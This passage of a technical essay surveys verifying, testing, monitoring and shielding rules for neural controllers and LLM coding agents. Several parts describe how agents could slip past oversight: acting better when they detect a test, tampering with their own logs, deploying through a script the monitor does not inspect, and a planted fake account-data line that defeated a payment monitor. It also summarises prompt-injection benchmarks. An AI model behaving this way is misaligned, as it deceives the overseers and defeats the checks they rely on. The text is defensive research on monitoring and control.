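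One set of problems in the competition does involve chatbots, including the task of recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools try to prove that this small network gives the right answer for every list in a region around several rewordings of a question. The proof covers neither the language model nor the chatbot that has to answer honestly.

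Rules about physical systems are more promising, because a tool can combine the network with equations of motion. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car in front, about 80 to 100 meters ahead, suddenly brakes. The rule is that for the next five seconds the gap must be at least 10 meters plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. The tool CORA proved in 3.2 seconds that the system obeys this rule. The mined STL formulas about gaps between cars are the same kind of rule, so an auditor could check one in this way.

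Across all 23 versions of the problems, CORA proved 14, disproved 7 and could not decide 2. In one of the undecided cases, a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds, the simulated runs looked stable, but the range of positions that CORA calculated kept growing until it was too wide to prove anything. Training can make proof easier. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points.

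### Mining rules from neurons

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a close equivalent of Daikon and ESC/Java for neural networks. The tool records the values of a network's neurons on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from them. Each path through the tree gives a candidate rule, such as "if these neurons are above these thresholds, the network's answer is 5". A solver then tries to prove each rule.

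In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one rule of this kind covered 81% of the training images of a 5, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. That rule used neurons in the last layer, close to the network's output. A rule for the digit 2 used neurons one layer earlier, and after 20 minutes the solver had ruled out only six of the nine other digits. Each proof covers only inputs within the range of the images used to find the rule. If a proof fails, Prophecy tries a smaller region and finally a single image, where the proof always succeeds but has little value because it covers only that image.

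Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict when CLIP will mistake a car for a truck or the reverse. Prophecy had 263,168 neuron values for each image but only a few hundred images, and it found rules that fit the training images perfectly. On new images, CLIP was right in 67% of the cases where the main rule predicted it would be. But the published rates imply that CLIP was right on 67% of all the test images, so the rule did not help predict when CLIP would be right. With so many neurons to choose from, some will fit a small sample by chance. Daikon's chance test is meant to reduce this problem.

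Even a proved rule of this kind describes only what the network does. To check whether an agent obeys rule B, an auditor could use Prophecy to look for neurons that predict untested releases, but would first need recorded examples of such releases.

### Searching for a violation

Without a proof, the next best option is to try to make the system break the rule. In a simulator, a search can use STL's robustness score to move towards a violation. Rule B has no such score, because an agent either releases untested code or doesn't. But a tester can still guess what might lead an agent to skip a test, such as a typo found after the tests have passed, a test suite that takes an hour, or a tight deadline.

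A single violation proves that the system doesn't always obey the rule, however the tester found it. A failure to find one is much harder to interpret. SobolBox, another tool in the 2025 competition, samples inputs widely, then moves towards those that produce extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "no violation" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organizers scored 55 of SobolBox's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, more than for any other tool.

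We also can't use a search to estimate how often violations will happen in normal use, because it is designed to pick unusual cases. For that, we need a random sample of ordinary sessions.

### What 300 clean sessions can show

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each session. The probability of n independent sessions without a violation is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this equal to 5%:

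(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 sessions with no violations, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, we would see no violations in 300 sessions less than 5% of the time. The calculation needs no access to the network and works equally well for a robot, a chatbot or a coding agent.

A rate of 1% may still be far too high. An agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day could release untested code in 100 of them. To lower the bound to one in 10,000 sessions, we would need about 30,000 sessions without a violation.

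The bound can also hide how little we have tested. Suppose 5% of sessions contain an edit after a passing test, the one case in which B demands more than A. Then only 15 of the 300 sessions test this part of the rule, and 15 clean sessions bound the violation rate in such cases at only about 18%. The overall bound of 1% holds as long as the mix of sessions stays the same. But if the agent moves to a team that often asks for last-minute changes, and 40% of its sessions include a late edit, the test results would be consistent with an overall violation rate as high as 7%.

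The sessions must also be independent. If a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each, and the agent handles each task much the same way every time, the sample is closer to ten sessions than to 300. With ten sessions, the bound is 26%. Developers who fix the agent after a violation and rerun the same tasks have a similar problem, because they chose the fix to pass those tasks. They need new tasks and, strictly speaking, must restart the count after every update.

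All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and changed how the engine ran. If an agent can detect tests and behaves better in them, clean results show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Suppose it fails to detect one test in ten. Then only 30 of the 300 sessions are evidence about real work, and the bound rises to almost 10%. The tester usually doesn't know which 30 they are, or whether there are any. Running more tests of the same kind won't help. Making the tests more realistic might, and checking a random sample of real sessions would, which is one reason to keep checking a system after its release.

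### Breaking the rule on purpose

In *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012), Gabel and Su test the rule rather than the system. They alter a program so that it breaks a mined rule, then run the program's tests. If the tests still pass, the program doesn't need the rule, so the rule is probably spurious.

The tool tests mined rules of the form "call a before b" by delaying a until just after b, the smallest change that breaks the rule. In one program, a mined rule required the code to mark a file as archived before recording whether it was a symbolic link. Swapping the two steps made no difference. In another program, a rule required the code to reset a compiler test before running it. Moving the reset after the run crashed the program, so that rule was real.

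Gabel and Su tried this on 7,848 mined rules from ten Java programs:

| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| The program broke the rule and still passed its tests | 4,303 (55%) |
| The tool could not break the rule | 963 (12%) |
| The program crashed before reaching the second call | 1,845 (24%) |
| The program failed because the rule was broken | 737 (9%) |

Only the last group counted as likely real rules. In 476 of these 737 cases, both calls ran without crashing but the tests failed later. A programmer could easily overlook rules like these. For example, one program silently damaged its search index if it saved changes after closing the index.

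The experiment took two weeks of computing time but hardly any human effort, unlike Legunsen and colleagues' review of alarms. Its main weakness is that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, so the tool may discard a good rule. Gabel and Su examined a random 25 of the 4,303 rules and found no such mistake. By the same calculation as before, the error rate could still be as high as 11%, or nearly 500 good rules. The rules whose programs crashed early are also doubtful, because the tool never really tested them.

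We could test rule C, which allows at most one deploy per session, in much the same way. We take a session such as (edit, pass, deploy), give the agent a second change to make, and let it deploy again in a sandbox, a copy of the system with no real users. If both deploys work, in this session and in others like it, C is spurious. We would learn more from this than from collecting more logs of sessions with a single deploy.

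Rule B is harder to test this way. Suppose we insert a small edit just before each deploy, so that the agent releases untested code, and the edit breaks the product one time in 20. The other 19 releases violate rule B but work fine. If we discarded rules because violating them usually does no harm, we would discard rule B, as well as the rule that people should wear seat belts. For rules that guard against occasional accidents, we have to compare how often releases fail with and without the rule, and how bad the failures are. That takes many more sessions, and we have to judge how much testing is worthwhile.

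### An obeyed rule may still be unwanted

A proof that a coding agent always obeys C would guarantee that the agent never makes a second release in a session, even when that causes harm by leaving a serious fault in the first release unrepaired. Nimmer and Ernst point out that no checker can assess how well a rule reflects what programmers intended, and this is also true of checkers for neural networks.

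Gabel and Su's method comes closer to answering that question, but the result depends on where the tests come from. Tests written by a program's developers record some of what they wanted. The tool can also create tests by running the original program on random inputs and treating its outputs as correct. A rule then counts as necessary if breaking it changes the outputs, even if the original outputs were wrong. The equivalent for an agent would be to compare each altered session with what the agent normally does, so rules that describe its bad habits could count as necessary too. Someone who knows what the releases are for has to look at the results to find out whether people want the rule.

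## Can a mined rule be monitored or enforced while the system runs?

Monitoring a rule is easier than proving or testing it because a monitor only checks the session in progress. A proof has to cover every session an agent could have, and test results have to generalize to real work. A monitor needs a record of the system's actions but no access to the network that produced them, so it works equally well for a simple release bot and a large language model.

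### A monitor for rule B

Rule B forbids a deploy after an edit until a test passes. Its monitor is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and may change state when an event arrives. The monitor needs three states: *clear*, *untested* and *broken*. The table gives the next state for each event.

| Current state | edit | pass | fail | deploy | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
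| Clear | Untested | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Untested | Untested | Clear | Untested | Broken | Untested |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The monitor starts in *clear*. In the good session (edit, fail, edit, pass, deploy), it moves to *untested* at the first edit, stays there until the test passes, and returns to *clear* before the deploy arrives. In the bad session (edit, pass, edit, deploy), it is in *untested* when the deploy arrives, so it moves to *broken* and reports a violation. If the monitor receives the deploy request before the release happens, there is still time to block the release.

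This table shows a gap in the rule more clearly than the formula does. If a test fails while the monitor is in *clear*, the monitor stays there, so B allows (edit, pass, fail, deploy), where the latest test run failed. That may be fine for a team with unreliable tests, but other teams would probably want to forbid it.

### Why some rules never get a final verdict

A monitor can give a final verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" only if no later event could change it, as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains. Otherwise the rule is undecided. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) divides the undecided cases by whether the rule would hold if the log ended now. A rule is then permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. For simple events like ours, the verdict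 follows from the automaton's current state and the states it can still reach.

The verdicts can look quite different for similar rules:

- Rule B is currently satisfied in *clear* and *untested*, and permanently violated in *broken*. It is never permanently satisfied, because an untested release could always come later.
- Rule A, which forbids deploys until some test has passed, is permanently satisfied as soon as one does.
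- "A passing test eventually follows every edit" is currently violated after each edit and currently satisfied after the next pass. It never gets a final verdict during the session, because another edit or another pass could always follow.

When the log ends, the current verdict becomes final, but some agents run indefinitely. For systems that behave partly at random, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that outputs its best guess, true or false, with a confidence level. The monitor has to observe which states the system visits and know a lower bound on the probability of any possible step. This method suits a coding agent poorly because the agent's state includes its whole log, so it hardly ever returns to the same state.

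A good monitor also reports a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Winkler and colleagues give an example in which a number must increase at every step and must equal 2 at some point. If it goes from 0 to 3, a violation is unavoidable, because the number can't reach 2 without decreasing. Two separate monitors, one for each requirement, would miss this because each requirement can still be met on its own.

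Monitoring mined rules one at a time can miss conflicts between them. Monitoring them together takes a lot of computation because the automaton for a long formula can be very large. To avoid building the automaton in advance, Winkler and colleagues tried rewriting the formula after each event into whatever remains to be checked. On formulas without arithmetic, this handled 18% more of their test cases than the automaton method, and running both in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods worked, the automaton was about twice as fast.

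### When the log is wrong

The monitor for B makes no mistakes about the events it receives, but those may differ from the events that happened. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of noise: lost, reordered, corrupted and repeated events. In practice, messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and lost drone data has forced engineers to adjust monitors by hand. The table gives examples for the deploy rules.

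| What happened | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (edit, pass, deploy) | (edit, deploy) | False alarm for B |
| (edit, pass, edit, deploy) | (edit, pass, deploy) | B misses the violation |
| (edit, pass, edit, deploy) | (edit, edit, pass, deploy) | B misses the violation |
| (edit, pass, deploy) | (edit, pass, deploy, deploy) | Correct for B, false alarm for C |

A second copy of an event never changes the state of the monitor for rule B, so duplicates can't make its result wrong. The monitor for rule C counts deploys, so a single duplicate deploy event can make its count wrong.

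*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) shows how to build monitors that limit the effect of lost events when the kind of loss is known. For B, such a monitor could track every state it might be in. After (edit, pass, unknown event, deploy), it can't determine whether the release was tested, since the unknown event may have been an edit. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses ways to estimate the probability of a violation in such cases. If a fifth of the events at that point are usually edits, the probability of a violation is about 20%.

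Estimates like this assume that events go missing by accident. An agent that can change its own log, or an attacker who controls the agent, could remove exactly the events that matter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of logs protected against tampering.

### Why a shield has to look ahead

A shield for B only has to run the monitor and refuse any deploy while the monitor is in *untested*. It never has to plan ahead, because the agent can always do something else. Other rules are harder to enforce because by the time an action would break the rule, no safe action is left.

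*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank. A learning system opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second, whether the valve is open or closed.

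Suppose the level is 94 liters and the system is about to open the valve. This breaks no rule yet, but if 2 liters flow in each second and none flow out, the level will reach 94 + 3 × 2 = 100 liters before the valve may close again. At 93 liters, it would reach only 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve may reopen.

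A program works out these limits in five steps:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, as for a monitor.
2. Describe what the environment can do with a second automaton. For the tank, this covers how the level can change each second.
3. Combine the two, so that each state records both the tank's level and how long the valve has been in its current position. The tank example has 602 combined states.
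4. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost. Then mark every state from which the environment can force a lost state, whatever the system does. Repeat this until there are no more states to mark.
5. During operation, allow only actions that lead to an unmarked state however the environment responds.

The marked states are like the backward reachable tubes that constraint inference recovers from the behavior of careful experts, but a program calculates the marked states from a rule and a model.

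A shield can give the system a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. The second design works even with a policy that was trained without a shield.

### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then make the system break the rule, whatever the system did next.

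These guarantees have conditions. The rule must be a safety rule, so a shield can't enforce "the agent eventually fixes the bug". The system must start in an unmarked state, the sensors must be accurate, and the model must include everything the environment can do. If a faulty pump delivered 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank, even though the shield worked as designed.

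The guarantee also covers the policy and the shield together, not the policy alone. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield has to stay on after training because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions. An auditor therefore learns very little from a shielded agent's perfect record about whether the policy alone obeys the rule. The auditor can learn much more from the number of times the shield had to step in.

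### Shields that accept some risk

Classical shields can be too strict when outcomes depend on chance. On a slippery floor, any step near a cliff might end in a fall, so the shield forbids all of them, however small the risk. A common alternative is to block only actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor. But Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that this gives no guarantee about the whole run, because small risks add up. If a shield allows a 1% risk of failure at each step, a run of 50 such steps fails about 40% of the time.

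It would be better to limit the risk of the whole run, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do this without sometimes interfering with an agent whose policy is safe enough. Their proof uses an example in which an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and one that always fails. Suppose a failure rate of up to 50% is acceptable. An agent that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms is then acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. A shield acting in room 1 has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield allows the bad action in both rooms, an agent that always takes it will fail every time. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable agent that takes the action only there.

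Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that start strict and allow more as they process more logs, without exceeding the overall limit. In their experiments, these shields allowed significantly more than the alternatives. Their main drawback is that they may need many logs to become permissive.

All of this still requires a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically, but only for small grid worlds whose rules are already in a program. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the model from experience, using a range for each probability rather than a single value. Its shields protect against the worst case within those ranges. They are safe with high confidence, and the system's performance improves as more samples narrow the ranges. The paper proves that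 its shields admit every policy that is safe in this worst-case sense. That seems to contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, so the two papers presumably define shields differently.

*RECREG* (2026) has a mode that needs no model and learns directly how dangerous each action is. Its estimates converge to the right values, but early ones may be wrong, so its guarantee is weaker than the classical one, which holds from the first step.

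### ClearView: enforcing mined rules in a web browser

ClearView, which Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009) describe in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software*, is probably the best example of a system that enforces mined rules. It protects finished programs without needing their source code. It works like this:

1. Daikon infers invariants from normal runs, such as "this number is at least 1" or "this call always goes to one of these three functions".
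2. Separate failure detectors watch for signs of an attack, such as a jump to code that isn't part of the program. They stop the program when they find one.
3. After the first attack, ClearView starts checking the invariants near the point of failure, but doesn't enforce them yet.
4. After two more attacks, it picks out invariants that fail during attacks and hold in normal runs.
5. It tries enforcing these, and drops any fix that lets the program fail or crash.

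In 2008, eleven engineers from the security company Sparta tried to defeat ClearView on behalf of DARPA, the US defense research agency. They had all of its source code and documentation. They attacked Firefox 1.0.0 with ten exploits that could each take over an unprotected browser.

ClearView's failure detectors, which work without mined rules, blocked all ten exploits. For seven of them, the mined rules allowed the browser to keep running during the attack instead of shutting down. In one case, the attack made Firefox calculate a negative length for a piece of text, which a copying routine then treated as a huge positive number. Daikon had mined the rule that the length was always at least 1, so ClearView set it to 1 and the attack failed.

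The seven fixes took between 4 and 12 attacks to find. According to Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software*, ClearView needed about five minutes on average. The three other exploits had different causes:

- ClearView's settings told it to look for invariants in too small a part of the program. With different settings, it found a fix.
- The training pages never exercised the relevant code enough. With more pages, it would have found a fix.
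- The right rule compared a sum of several lengths with another length, which Daikon can't express.

The attackers also tried to make ClearView cause harm. They couldn't get it to apply a fix without an attack, and they found no legitimate page that the patched browser handled incorrectly. Daikon had learned its invariants from only twelve web pages, and so little data usually produces many spurious rules. But ClearView enforced a rule only if it failed during attacks and held in normal use, and kept enforcing it only if the browser kept working.

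The test favored the approach in one respect, because Perkins and colleagues had chosen the twelve pages to exercise features with known weaknesses. The approach also depends on a quick, reliable failure detector. A bad fix crashes Firefox within seconds, but a bad software release may cause no visible problem for weeks.

### VIGIL: checking an agent's tool calls

For language-model agents, the natural place to check a rule is the tool call, because the agent can't change a file or send a message without one. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of the same name that checks each call before it runs. People wrote its rules, which come from the documentation of skills rather than from mined behavior. Skills are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. One database skill, for example, requires the agent to stop if the skill's command-line program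 is missing or out of date.

VIGIL first converts the agent's calls into a standard list of events. A language model then translates the documentation into formal rules, using only actions and values that occur in the session. After that, a solver checks, without a language model, whether the next call would break a rule and, if so, identifies the event responsible. The user can then stop the agent, approve the call, or go back to an earlier point and let the agent try again.

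The formal rules can also require two events to concern the same thing. We could improve the deploy rules by forbidding the deployment of a version unless that same version has passed a test. If the log records version numbers, this single rule blocks (edit, pass, edit, deploy), as B does, and a lone untested deploy, as A does.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded sessions, 72 of which broke a rule:

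| Method | Violating sessions caught (of 72) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that reads the whole session | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which allows only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which checks one proposed action at a time | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage is large here because many of the violations involve several steps. It was only slightly better than the best alternative on two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to detect the violation.

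Some of VIGIL's errors occur when a language model translates the rules. One rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one meeting. Other errors involve actions VIGIL can't observe. One agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but VIGIL observed only the call to the script.

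VIGIL takes an average of 4.38 seconds per session. The solver takes 0.27 seconds of that, and translation takes nearly all the rest. Users could translate each skill once and save the result.

Almost half of the test sessions broke a rule, but if only 1% did, about 91% of VIGIL's alarms would be false. In 216 sessions with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them.

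### Rules about approval

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five general rules by hand, each requiring an agent to have approval before doing something risky, such as deleting data, sending money or sharing files. They then ran a standard monitor on recorded sessions from existing benchmarks.

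On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in text that the agent reads, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless sessions. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless sessions. On STAC, a set of attacks built from innocent-looking steps, they flagged 71.8% of the attacks.

The rules did poorly on harmless sessions because AgentDojo's users never approve anything. Each session contains one message from the user, and the agent then works alone. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every risky action, and the monitor's memory of earlier events makes no difference. The same rules would suit the τ-bench benchmark much better, because its users talk to the agent throughout, and in 52.5% of sessions they give permission before the agent changes anything.

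The researchers had to correct their first method of identifying approval. They had searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", but this also matched unrelated tools named after the messaging service Slack.

A more specific rule did better in banking. The general rule about payments flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless sessions. When Kekatos and colleagues narrowed it to payments to people who didn't appear in earlier account data, it flagged 70% of attacks and 24% of harmless sessions. The banking test included only 25 harmless sessions, but the improvement also appeared across many more sessions with other models.

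Attackers could get around this version by planting one line that looked like account data, which made the monitor accept 94% of the payments it would otherwise have flagged. Having the monitor accept only data returned by a lookup the agent had made stopped the attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

The warnings don't always come early enough, either. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was broken before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In 17.7%, the warning came only at the harmful call, when a shield could still block it but a person reading alerts would be too late. In the rest, there was no warning. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules can help people decide which sessions to review but shouldn't be used to block anything.

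Both studies used recordings or simulated tools, so they don't show how an agent would react to being blocked. An agent that can't deploy directly might write a script that deploys for it, and VIGIL wouldn't inspect the script's contents. Neither study enforced rules mined from agent logs, and AgentGuard's mined rules were only advice to the agent.

### What happens when the enforced rule is wrong?

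A shield enforces a bad rule just as reliably as a good one. Here is what shields for the three deploy rules would do:

| Session | Shield for A | Shield for B | Shield for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (edit, pass, deploy, edit, pass, deploy) | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks the second deploy |
| (edit, pass, edit, deploy) | Allows it | Blocks the deploy | Allows it |
| (deploy) | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |

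The shield for C blocks every legitimate second release, including urgent repairs. The proof that a shield interferes as little as possible still holds, because "as little as possible" means only as much as enforcing C requires.

The problem is harder to notice with a shield that enforces only A. One passing test at the start of a session allows every later deploy, however many untested edits come in between. The shield would correctly report that no session had broken its rule, so people might reasonably conclude that the agent had stopped releasing untested code.

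Enforcement can also make a bad rule look better supported. Once the shield for C is running, no new session contains two successful deploys, so anyone who later mines those logs will find that C fits all of them and will have far more data supporting C than before. To avoid this, the logs need to record what the agent tried to do as well as what the shield allowed, and the miner has to treat blocked attempts separately.

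Whether to block at all depends on how often the alarms are right. Let p be the share of alarms that are real violations. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongly blocked action)

In the Java study, 97.89% of the mined rules' alarms were false, so blocking actions that raise an alarm would be worthwhile only if a real violation did at least 46 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action. For VIGIL's alarms on companies' skills, where 10 out of 44 were unconfirmed, a real violation would only need to do about 0.3 times as much harm. Blocking based on poor rules might be justified to prevent a bank transfer to a thief, but not to prevent a badly formatted report.

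### Logging, overrides and revision

The simplest precaution is to run a new rule as a monitor that only logs alarms before enforcing it. Rule C would fail this trial by raising a false alarm the first time an agent made two good releases in a session. Real violations aren't blocked during the trial, which may be unacceptable if a single one could be disastrous. Someone also has to read the alarms, and even after 300 independent sessions without a false alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. The trial also wouldn't reveal rule A's weakness, because A raises no alarm when an agent releases an untested edit. To find such misses, someone has to review sessions in which the rule raised no alarm.

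Another option is to let a person override the shield. If an agent needs to release an urgent repair, the shield for C sends someone an approval request instead of blocking the release. This works well if such requests are rare. But if the alarms were as unreliable as those in the Java study, people would receive about 46 mistaken requests for every justified one, and they would probably start approving them without looking. Each request also delays the agent until somebody answers. The approval has to be specific, too. Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying approval of a payment to the exact recipient and amount, since an attacker could otherwise reuse it. For a release, the person would approve one version of the code rather than releases in general.

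If people keep overriding a rule for the same reason, they should change it. A team would drop C, and after its first untested release would replace A with B or with the rule about versions. ClearView can revise its fixes automatically because crashes reveal the bad ones. A coding agent's mistakes are rarely that obvious, so somebody has to decide each time whether the rule or the agent was wrong. If the team always changes the rule, it will end up with rules that allow whatever the agent does.

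Exceptions carry a risk too. If the team lets the agent skip the tests for changes to documentation, the shield needs a reliable way to recognize documentation, because the agent could finish sooner by putting code where the shield doesn't expect it. The team also has to rebuild the shield and repeat the trial after each change to the rule. Until it finishes, it must either enforce a rule it knows is wrong or enforce none.
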